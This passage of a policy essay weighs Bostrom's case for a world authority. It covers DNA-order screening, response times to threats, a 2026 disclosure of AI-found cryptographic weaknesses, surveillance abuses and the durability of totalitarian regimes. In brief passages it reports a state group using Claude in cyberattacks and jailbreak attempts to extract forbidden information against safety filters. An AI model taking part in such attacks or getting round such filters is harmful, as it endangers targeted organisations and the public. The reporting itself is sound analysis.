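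Intelligence agencies chose to wait in the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to a European uranium-enrichment company. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and reported him. Ruud Lubbers, then a Dutch minister and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the Dutch authorities had wanted to arrest Khan but the CIA had asked them to let him go so that it could follow him. Khan took secret designs home and helped Pakistan build its bomb. From the late 1980s, his network sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

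American and British agencies had penetrated Khan's network by about 2000, but they did not act openly until October 2003, when they had a ship carrying equipment for Libya diverted to Italy. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

The agencies had reasons to wait, since an early arrest would have exposed their sources and might have left the rest of the network intact. Washington also needed Pakistan's help, first against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and then against al-Qaeda. A world authority that needed no allies would have been freer to act, which is one argument for a singleton, but it would still have had to choose between stopping a plot early and learning more about it. Waiting was harmful even with nuclear technology, which takes years to turn into a weapon, and would be far riskier with a finished pathogen.

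The case of He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, tested how well scientists monitor one another. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Most scientists in the field considered this reckless, and several had known in advance. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy that April. Mello replied that he disapproved and asked not to be kept informed, but he stayed on as an adviser until the news broke. Researchers at Stanford University had also heard of He's plans and urged caution. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in 2019.

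These scientists disapproved but kept it private. It wasn't obvious whom they should have told, and in 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee recommended a confidential way to report such work. He Jiankui's experiment endangered a few children rather than a civilisation, and colleagues might speak up sooner about a weapon. But it took a defector to break the silence around Biopreparat, which suggests that nobody should count on colleagues to speak up.

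### Companies that watch their customers

Suppliers can monitor people who would never confide in a colleague. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, do both voluntarily, and by a common estimate they hold about 80 per cent of the market. A careful attacker would go to one of the other companies, so the share of attackers they stop could be lower. Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored providers make DNA than let anybody buy a machine to do it.

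Tests of the screening have gone badly. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, with the FBI's approval, they had ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers and received them from 36. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The flaw was handled well once it was found, but it had affected every company that used the same programs, so several monitors give much less protection when they run the same software than when they are independent.

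Screening rules are patchy. In the United States, a 2024 framework required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen orders. An executive order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in early 2026 would impose them on American suppliers. If a rule covered only Europe and the United States, attackers could still order elsewhere, unless it also penalised trade with suppliers that don't screen, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

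AI developers can monitor use more closely than most suppliers because requests pass through their own computers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which, by its account, a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. The company investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and warned the targets, but the attackers had already broken into a few of the organisations. Such reports show that developers catch some misuse, but not what share, since companies publish only what they have found.

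Automated filters, which come close to tripwire monitoring, have done well in tests. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that one set of filters cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden information from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while wrongly refusing an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. That error rate is bearable for a chatbot, where a false alarm leaves a question unanswered, but would be intolerable as a rule for arrests. The filters protect only the models that a company runs itself. Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where its developer cannot monitor how it is used.

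## How fast threats move and how fast institutions answer

Distributed governance relies largely on reputation, persuasion and penalties that follow a breach, all of which take time. Other governments have to learn that a state has cheated, agree on what happened and choose a response, which may then take years to hurt the offender. Late discovery already makes promises harder to keep in the repeated game. The further objection about speed is that even if everyone learned of an attack at once and wanted to stop it, the damage could be complete before they agreed on what to do. Better motives or harsher penalties wouldn't help, so on this view only an authority that can decide alone and act everywhere is fast enough.

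Bostrom starts with the Cold War, when both sides accepted that a nuclear war could begin by accident. Scrapping most of the weapons would have reduced the risk and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Agreements are slow because someone has to explain why they are needed, answer objections, settle the details and set up a way to carry them out. By the time one reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind.

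The warning could be far shorter than that. Bostrom imagines a biology laboratory publishing a result and a blogger then explaining how anybody could use it for mass destruction, which might leave hours or days to respond. Protection might even have to be in place before the danger was clear to everyone, if people could plausibly deny the danger or if explaining it widely would spread the dangerous knowledge. Since a surveillance system able to stop such an attack would take many years to build, Bostrom concludes that the capacity must exist beforehand, although the authorities need not use it fully until an emergency.

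This is a strong argument for preparing, but it leaves open who should hold the prepared powers.

### Measured times

| Threat | Time |
|---|---|
| Slammer, a computer worm of January 2003 | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first; reached 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes |
| Land-based nuclear missile between Russia and the United States | About 30 minutes |
| Software flaw, from disclosure to first attack (a WordPress plugin, April 2025, among the fastest recorded that year) | 4 hours |
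| COVID-19, early doubling time | 3 to 7 days, depending on the estimate |

| Institution | Time |
|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO), from first report of COVID-19 to declaring an emergency | 30 days |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, from the decision to negotiate | 3½ years to adoption; not in force after 5 |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 13 years to a decision to start drafting rules |
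| Chemical Weapons Convention, from the first working group to entry into force | 17 years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, from the start of negotiations | Not in force after nearly 33 years |

Some software flaws have a negative time, because attackers find and use them before anyone discloses them.

The time it takes to make a treaty can be compared with the time between the first sign that a weapon is possible and its use. This is fairer than comparing it with a missile's flight time, because officers who receive a missile warning follow rules written long before. The United States dropped two atomic bombs 12 years after Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The chemical weapons treaty took longer than that to negotiate and bring into force, and it dealt with weapons that armies had first used on a large scale in 1915.

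The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have also fallen behind the technology. A UN panel reported in 2021 that such weapons may already have pursued retreating fighters in Libya. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to draft rules but, according to The Science Diplomat, did not settle whether the rules would be binding. The forum works by consensus, so any member can hold up a decision.

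Unanimity explains much of the delay. The test-ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. Nine haven't, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Suppose that each country takes three years on average to ratify, and that any country yet to ratify is equally likely to do so in any given month. Half of the 44 would ratify within about two years, but the last would take 13 years on average. The Pandemic Agreement needs ratification by only 60 of the WHO's 194 members, which would take about 13 months on the same assumptions. It stalled before ratification could begin. Governments adopted the main text in May 2025 but postponed an annex on sharing pathogen samples and their benefits, and countries can't sign until the annex is settled.

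A majority rule would therefore remove much of the delay without a supreme authority, but it wouldn't bring in the countries that refuse. For the test ban, those include several of the most important countries.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government before announcing the findings, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

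The encryption case is useful because rival companies and several governments had to deal quickly with a danger they could not fully explain. Broken encryption would not by itself meet Bostrom's threshold for catastrophe.

AI labs began private talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and a federal centre for AI standards in the summer, according to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of reporting by the news site Axios. Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause the work. *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (The Block, 2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that Anthropic had held off since October and that Google nearly stopped its research in November.

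On 2 December three US agencies disclosed, in a statement published by the NSA, that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It also told them to isolate and monitor systems they couldn't fix at once, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. Eight technology companies endorsed the guidance the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

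Competitors and officials went from private talks to a common public plan in roughly half a year, apparently by request rather than legal order. That is very fast by the standards of arms control, and it was possible largely because others had already done the slow preparatory work. The replacement standards existed, and an American rule requiring quantum-resistant algorithms in new national security equipment was due to start on 1 January, as Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. An executive order earlier in the year had moved the deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. In Britain, about 70 per cent of internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, a senior official told Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms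 new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Bostrom is right that the capacity has to exist beforehand, but here many independent bodies had built it.

The gaps are serious, and the largest is unequal access to information. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) complains that the American standards body, NIST, issued only one short statement, which named no algorithms. As he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Engineers have had to guess which algorithms are weak from the methods the NSA told people to remove, and Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that takes important systems down. This is Szilard's dilemma again, since naming the weak algorithms would help defenders set priorities but also show attackers where to look. Vitalik Buterin complained that Ethereum now has to make decisions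 based on "whisper networks", and Bitcoin fell by more than 20 per cent in a week.

Allied governments were not warned equally. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels and confirmed that it was new and valid. European Union officials had to assess the risk and reassure the public without reliable information, according to Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, a Serbian summary of Politico's reporting. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expects Europe to get the key facts late.

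The extent of the pause is also unclear. Reuters' sources say all three companies have stopped, but according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the joint statement suggests that the two companies are still running tests. Even a full pause agreed with Washington wouldn't bind laboratories elsewhere. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work.

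For some data, the warning time is negative. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt once they can. Later upgrades will not protect messages that have already been collected.

Replacing the old encryption will take years. In August more than 100 companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), but Britain has kept its timetable. Its highest-priority systems are due to switch by the end of 2030 according to Martin, or by 2031 according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, and everything else by 2035.

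An authority over the whole world could have extended the pause to every laboratory and briefed every government. It would still have had to replace the encryption in an enormous number of devices, many of which nobody has listed. It also might not have disclosed the weaknesses any sooner. The NSA both makes and breaks codes, and Soghoian raises the possibility that it already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, but a single agency with both jobs would always be tempted to do so.

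The case also shows how an emergency can expand an agency's power without public rules. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the government's review of unreleased AI models to a secret regulatory regime, and Constantin adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. The NSA is now considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies. It is also considering a right to see significant code-breaking results first.

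In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* publicly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. No production system used HAWK, so publishing the attack endangered nobody and the designers could act at once.

The outcome of the December case is unknown. The companies and agencies have not named the weak algorithms. According to Soghoian, Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet, was broken, though Schneier noted that cryptographers define "broken" differently than most people. It is also unclear whether anyone else has found the same flaws, or whether the migration will finish before someone exploits them.

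### Authority delegated in advance

Supporters of distributed governance can reply that institutions respond quickly when people already have the authority to act, wherever those people work. The response to Heartbleed is good evidence for this. Two teams independently found the bug in April 2014, in a widely used encryption library, where it let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. The library's volunteers published a fix on the day of the announcement, and thousands of administrators installed it without asking anyone's permission. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, who scanned the internet during the response, found that none of the 100 most popular websites was still vulnerable after two days.

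The WHO was much slower over COVID-19, although it is a single body with a worldwide remit. It picked up reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Only the director-general can declare an international emergency, after taking advice from a committee. The committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the director-general declared the emergency on 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that the declaration could have come at the first meeting, eight days earlier. If infections were doubling every 7.4 days, as one early study estimated, they doubled once in that time. If they were doubling every three days, they would have grown more than sixfold.

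Many governments then did little until March. The declaration gave the WHO no power to make them act, so an earlier declaration might have changed less than the arithmetic suggests. Centralising a decision does little good if other bodies still control whether it is carried out.

The software teams had an easier task in one respect, because a website that installs a fix protects itself whatever its neighbours do, whereas a country that controls an outbreak can be reinfected from abroad. Independent teams also tend to respond quickly on average, but the last few can take much longer. About 3 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable to Heartbleed nearly two months later. Slammer spread through a flaw for which Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier. If every participant must act to prevent a harm, delay by the last 3 per cent may be enough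 to let it happen.

Some of that delay was easy to remove. Durumeric and colleagues emailed a random half of the operators who hadn't fixed Heartbleed, and those operators were 47 per cent more likely to fix it than the others. A body that can only scan and send messages can therefore speed up a decentralised response, though most of the operators emailed had still not fixed the flaw when the researchers checked.

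### Where a single authority would be quicker

A response consists of detecting the danger, deciding what to do and acting on the decision, and centralisation affects each differently.

Many independent watchers usually detect a danger sooner than a single one would. If ten independent watchers would each take 30 days on average to notice something, the first will notice after about three days. A central authority can delay the release of what they find. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by early January 2020, but the national health commission told laboratories not to publish without permission. The sequence became public on 11 January only because one team released it anyway. Developers abroad began designing vaccines from it within days.

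One official with clear authority decides faster than a committee that needs consensus. A singleton could have such an official, but so could a hospital or a power company. A singleton has the advantage when decision-makers disagree and the decision has to bind all of them. If half the world's governments want to halt flights and half don't, giving one official in each government the power to decide won't resolve the disagreement.

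Central power makes the most difference at the stage of acting, provided that the action has to happen everywhere or against someone's will. On 23 January the Chinese authorities closed Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, with about eight hours' notice. The same state had delayed releasing the genetic sequence, but it moved extremely fast once it decided to act. The WHO needed China's consent to enter. Its staff made a brief visit to Wuhan on 20 January, and a full international mission began work only in mid-February. A body with a right of entry could have had investigators there in the first week of January, about two to six doublings before the brief visit. A partial singleton could hold that right, because it requires power over only one kind of danger.

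The speed objection to distributed governance is weaker for the fastest threats, because no authority can respond to them in time. At its initial rate, the Slammer worm would have needed about two and a half minutes to spread from one machine to the roughly 75,000 it eventually infected. Only fixes already installed or automated responses could have protected machines in that time. A singleton could help against missiles by removing them years in advance, but once they were in flight it would have the same half hour as anyone else. A central decision-maker's speed matters most for dangers that unfold over hours to weeks, such as an outbreak or a newly published method of attack.

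### The price of being ready

Emergency powers prepared in advance can be abused. Bostrom calls a surveillance system held in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns about home cameras that the state activates only by warrant. His concern is that officials might respect the rules for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there when worse officials took over. Bostrom answers that a system built carefully in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one built in panic. This is plausible but hard to test, and the careful system could instead make the dangerous one more likely, because a panicked government could expand it.

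Emergency powers can outlast their emergencies even in democracies. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. It ended after two years, but only after parliament had written modified versions of several of its powers into ordinary law.

Delegation has its own danger, as nuclear weapons show. A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has reason to let subordinates fire back, but then more people could start a war by mistake. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the United States had delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command for a significant part of the Cold War. Keeping the authority at the top is also risky. During the coup attempt against Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

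Requiring several independent parties to approve, as Bostrom suggests for surveillance, reduces both dangers and need not add much delay. Suppose that five parties each have a 95 per cent chance of answering within an hour. If all five must approve, the system responds in time only 77 per cent of the time. If any three are enough, it responds in time 99.9 per cent of the time. If each party also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving an abusive request, three or more of the five would approve it less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single official. These figures hold only if the parties' errors are independent, and a government that appointed all five would undo most of the benefit.

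When even an hour is too long to wait, machines have to respond without approval, and they make mistakes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to help its software recognise new kinds of attack. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then an error in the update had crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Because CrowdStrike could send a defence to its customers almost at once, it could send a mistake just as quickly. If independent teams had each tested the update first, the defence would have arrived later, but most of them would have caught the error.

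An automatic response is worthwhile if it prevents more damage each year than its false alarms cause. Suppose a serious attack comes once in 50 years and an immediate response would prevent 500 units of damage, or 10 units a year on average. If the system also misfires four times a year, each misfire must cause less than 2.5 units of damage for the system to be worthwhile.

Automated responses make more sense where mistakes are easy to reverse. A supplier's software can hold a suspicious DNA order for a day, and a mistaken hold usually does no worse than annoy a customer. Automatic nuclear retaliation is much harder to justify because a launch can't be reversed. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American displays show incoming Soviet missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Officers had time to establish that the alarm was false because the computer had no authority to fire.

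## The record of concentrated power

Bostrom lists several ways other countries can limit the damage when a government misuses its powers. Competitors can overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, and other states can invade it or otherwise intervene. Some of its people can emigrate. Inventions from abroad may eventually reach those who stay, and the example of more successful societies may inspire them to reform or revolt. None of this would help against a bad singleton, because there would be no other countries.

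How serious that loss would be depends on how often powerful governments turn murderous and how often outsiders have stopped them.

### Killing by governments and by others

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel spent much of his career counting "democide", his word for murder by government. Rummel's *20th Century Democide* puts the total for 1900 to 1999 at 262 million people, up from his earlier estimate of 174 million. He added 50 million deaths in colonies and 38 million in the Chinese famine of 1958–62. According to Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005), two popular books by Jung Chang, one of them a biography of Mao written with Jon Halliday, persuaded him to revise his Chinese figures.

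Other scholars think Rummel counted too many deaths. The genocide scholar Barbara Harff complained that he almost always chose numbers close to the highest guesses, though she accepts that nobody can collect fully reliable figures for the whole world. In *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (2004), Dulić checked the estimates for communist Yugoslavia and found that they relied largely on hearsay and highly biased authors. Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel out, but they don't when they are far apart. If the lowest estimate is 100,000 and the highest is a million, the midpoint of 550,000 depends almost entirely on the higher one. Rummel defended his work, but Dulić objected in *A Reply to Rummel* (2004) that Rummel never dealt with the quality of his sources.

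A Foreign Affairs review of Valentino's *Final Solutions* gives a range of 60 to 150 million victims of genocide and mass killing in the twentieth century. Even the lowest figure averages 600,000 a year.

Non-state groups have killed far fewer people. *Trends in One-sided Violence by Non-state Actors* (Eck and Hultman, 2016) uses Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) data on civilians deliberately killed by armed groups. In that data, rebels and militias killed an average of 6,598 civilians a year between 1989 and 2014, or about 172,000 in total. Knoema cites a database in which terrorists killed more than 310,000 people between 1970 and 2014, about 6,900 a year.

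So governments seem to have killed roughly ninety times as many people per year, even on the lowest estimate. But the comparison is unfair, because Rummel's total includes famine, which the UCDP leaves out, and because the worst government killing took place before the UCDP's records begin. Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024) puts deaths from deliberate violence against civilians between 1989 and 2025 at about 1.3 million. It also counts 800,000 conflict deaths in Rwanda, most of them in the 1994 genocide, which UCDP's *Government of Rwanda* attributes to the government and its militias. That leaves roughly half a million victims outside Rwanda in 37 years, and non-state groups killed a large share of them.

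The most recent figures even suggest the opposite. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) reports about 76,500 deaths from such violence in 2025, the most since 1994. PRIO's *Conflict trends* gives 14,200 for 2024 and attributes the increase to Sudan, where a paramilitary force massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher. The governments of Syria and Tanzania also killed civilians in 2025, according to a UCDP analyst interviewed by Arizona Public Radio (2026).

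Yet the deadliest "non-state" groups have mostly had state support. The Sudanese force grew out of militias that the government in Khartoum had armed. Rwanda's army supported the rebels who killed about 30,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1996, the largest case in Eck and Hultman's data. Rummel counted such groups as de facto governments if they controlled territory. Small private groups without state support have killed very few people by comparison.

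The record gives good reason to fear governments, but it is weaker evidence about future technology. Non-state groups killed fewer people partly because they lacked armies, railways and control over food supplies, and they would need none of those to kill with a pathogen that spreads by itself. These governments also all existed in a world of many states, and independent neighbours may have limited the killing but didn't prevent it.

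### Does power itself kill?

Rummel concluded that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely". If so, a singleton would be extremely dangerous whatever its constitution said. Harff considers this too simple, because she sees a regime's power as a permissive condition for mass violence, not its root cause. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, but its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy in 1989–90, when it sent out military squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 suspected rebels and supporters.

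Harff points to more specific conditions. Mass killing often follows an abrupt change of rulers, when new leaders suppress their opponents. It is most likely in civil wars where a regime faces a major armed challenge. Regimes are also more prone to it if they rest on an ethnic minority or hold an ideology that excludes part of the population.

On this account, a singleton would be most dangerous while taking power, because it would be a new regime with armed opponents. Once nobody could challenge it, one of the usual motives for mass killing would be weaker. An exclusionary ideology would remain dangerous. Harff attributes the largest death tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Germany and Cambodia, to attempts to remake society according to a doctrine.

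Valentino finds that the impulse for mass killing usually comes from a small group of powerful leaders, often without active support from the wider society. He therefore argues that prevention should focus on disarming those leaders and removing them from office. If the leaders of a singleton planned a mass killing, only its own officials or subjects could disarm or remove them.

### How totalitarian regimes ended

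In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks how long totalitarian regimes can last. These regimes try to change human behaviour radically, and typically have an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media and the economy. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have been quite durable, but the main totalitarian ones have not.

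| Regime | Length of its most extreme period | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | 12 years | Foreign armies |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | Under 4 years | A Vietnamese invasion |
| Soviet Union under Stalin | About 25 years | Stalin's death in 1953; the party itself fell in 1991 |
| China under Mao | 27 years | Mao's death in 1976, then Deng Xiaoping's reforms |
| North Korea | 78 years so far | Nothing yet |

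Invasion ended two of these regimes, and nobody could invade a singleton. Caplan thinks Hitler faced no serious internal opposition after he became dictator and would have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy.

Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders were no longer willing to accept the harm it did. The systems' failures don't explain the change, he points out, because Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who began moderate reforms and lost control of them.

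Caplan argues that the successors lost faith mainly because they could see other countries. Senior officials were especially likely to travel, and they could tell that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting off contact with the outside world, but it would then fall behind in technology and might eventually become weak enough for its neighbours to remove it.

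A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its elites would have no better society to compare it with. Stagnation might even help the government, since a ruler who forbids all change doesn't need to work out which changes are dangerous.

Technology might also solve the succession problem. Caplan doubts better surveillance would make much difference, because regimes with committed leaders were already safe. After Stalin, for example, the Soviet state kept people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater threat to these regimes came from secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify them before they rose to the top, and drugs might make the population docile. Longer lives for dictators would postpone the succession problem. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine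 had been able to keep them in peak condition.

The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits, because there were few such regimes and the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that they count as roughly one case. North Korea also fits his argument poorly, because power there has passed from father to son twice despite a much richer neighbor whose people speak the same language. Succession may therefore be easier to manage than the Soviet and Chinese examples suggest, which would make even a single totalitarian state more durable than he thinks.

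Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gives a single world government at most a one-in-five chance of forming, since a higher chance would push his overall estimate above 5 per cent. He calls the numbers guesswork. They are useful mainly for showing how much weight he puts on political division, since he thinks the outcome is 250 times as likely under a single government as in a world with as many countries as now.

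A bad singleton might also be worse at preventing misuse. Caplan writes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such regimes can mobilise enormous resources against a danger they take seriously, and Stalin's scientists built an atomic bomb remarkably fast.

### Lock-in without a tyrant

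Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent any internal challenge. This would be a lock-in, which the people living under it could no longer change. Even well-meaning rulers could cause one. If a world government had formed in 1750, its founders would probably have regarded slavery as normal and might have protected it by law. Instead, some governments abolished slavery decades before others, and the British navy then used force against other countries' slave traders.

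Lock-in also has an advantage, because a ban on a civilisation-ending weapon is only useful if it lasts. But lock-in would preserve mistakes too. This is a reason to make very few things permanent, and to choose prohibitions that future generations are unlikely to regret.

### Powers granted for a narrow purpose

Caplan's doubts about surveillance concern regimes that are already totalitarian. In a constitutional state, officials can use surveillance to harass critics long before anyone abolishes elections, and they have often used it for purposes that the original law or promise did not cover.

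In 1963 US Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved FBI wiretaps on Martin Luther King to look for communist influence. The FBI also bugged King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him recordings with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. A Senate committee exposed the campaign in 1975.

A more recent American programme collects the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had misused the resulting database more than 278,000 times, in one case to look up 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In Britain, Poole council followed a family for three weeks in 2008 under a law best known for its use against terrorism and serious crime, because officials suspected the parents of lying about their address to get a school place. Singapore's government promised in 2020 that its COVID-19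 tracing app would be used only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain the data.

None of these governments became a tyranny, and each abuse led to some correction. A tribunal ruled against Poole. Singapore's parliament restricted police access to seven categories of serious crime. The FBI changed its procedures, and its searches for Americans' data fell by more than 90% within a year. These corrections depended on courts, legislators and journalists who could act without the agency's permission. They also came late, by 12 years in King's case. Such a delay would give officials a long time to use the same powers to make themselves irremovable.

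The four cases all come from countries where such abuses become public. Dictatorships presumably abuse surveillance more and document it less, so nobody can calculate a reliable rate of abuse from published scandals.

### Would a world government add to the danger?

Some of Bostrom's critics argue that a global surveillance state would increase the risk of catastrophe overall, even if its founders wanted to reduce it. A government can't police technology unless it stays in power, so it would have to suppress dissent. Many people would resent constant monitoring, and crushing their resistance could itself kill an enormous number of people. The government would also tend to ban far more than dangerous inventions, because any rapid change can create new rivals, as trade and industry once did for Europe's landowning nobility. It might even ban technologies that would protect against other dangers.

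The critics also expect the government to search deliberately for black balls, because it would want dangerous technology for itself. In their view, it would need nuclear weapons or something similar to defeat breakaway regions, and powerful AI to interpret recordings of everybody on Earth.

Their last objection is that Bostrom tends to assume that a body able to solve a global problem would choose to do so. Existing governments could easily tax pollution within their own borders, but many subsidise fossil fuels instead, because the beneficiaries lobby hard and everyone else hardly notices the cost. A world government could spread such costs over more taxpayers, and would probably attract even more determined lobbying.

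The point about motives is persuasive, because being large does not make a government public-spirited. The prediction about weapons is less persuasive. Rival states have a strong reason to develop new weapons because they fear that others will get them first, and a singleton would have no rival states to fear. It might still want better tools against rebels, but it would rarely need a new pathogen to put down a rebellion. The whole argument is also directed at Bostrom's most extreme sketch, the High-tech Panopticon. The same critics accept that international policing of a few specific dangers could do some good.

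### A constitution for the world

Defenders of a singleton reply that it need not be a dictatorship. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately maintain different societies and regional diversity within itself. This would restore some of the lost protections, because people could move between regions and a badly run region could learn from its neighbours. He also warns against assuming that every singleton would have the usual faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers.

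Internal diversity helps much more against bad regional government than against a central authority that has gone wrong, because the regions exist only as long as the centre tolerates them.

In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start as a democracy, and that the danger is what happens to it later. Bostrom has also suggested that one country could form a world government by using a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would let other countries catch up too quickly for this to work.

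If the authority were a superintelligent machine, a constitution might be harder to enforce. Rost tests such an authority against six requirements that people usually make of unelected bodies like central banks, including accountability and the possibility of correction. He finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Better institutional design might fix two of these failures, by limiting the machine's remit and making the institution more resilient. The other two are harder to fix: citizens could not understand the reasons for the machine's decisions, and they would permanently lack effective control over it even if it always treated them well. The checks would also tend to fail together, because each depends on people understanding what the machine is doing. A legislature, by contrast, can supervise a central bank because economists outside the bank also understand interest rates.

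Supporters of a singleton can also point out, and Caplan agrees, that separate states may all become tyrannies. In Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian powers divide the world, and none sets an example that could embarrass the others. If each of three powers independently had a 30 per cent chance of being totalitarian at a given time, the chance that all three were would be 2.7 per cent. With ten powers it would be 0.0006 per cent. But their fates would not be independent, since tyrannies conquer their neighbours and a technology that entrenches one dictator would be available to others. Having more states still helps, but a world of three large blocs would be much less safe than its formal division suggests.

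Caplan's deeper worry is that a limited authority won't stay limited. He imagines a global environmental agency with the power to achieve its goals. Since almost all economic activity affects the environment, the agency would make much of its members' domestic policy and might grow into a political union, as the European Economic Community grew into the European Union. His example is a good warning about broad mandates, but it applies less to an agency that inspects one type of laboratory, because few domestic policies involve such laboratories.

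### The danger of getting there

Trying to create even a good singleton might start a terrible war. Bostrom acknowledges the risk of trying to create one by force while opponents are still strong, and adds that trying to prevent one can be dangerous too. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control, even at the risk of war, but the US government didn't take his advice.

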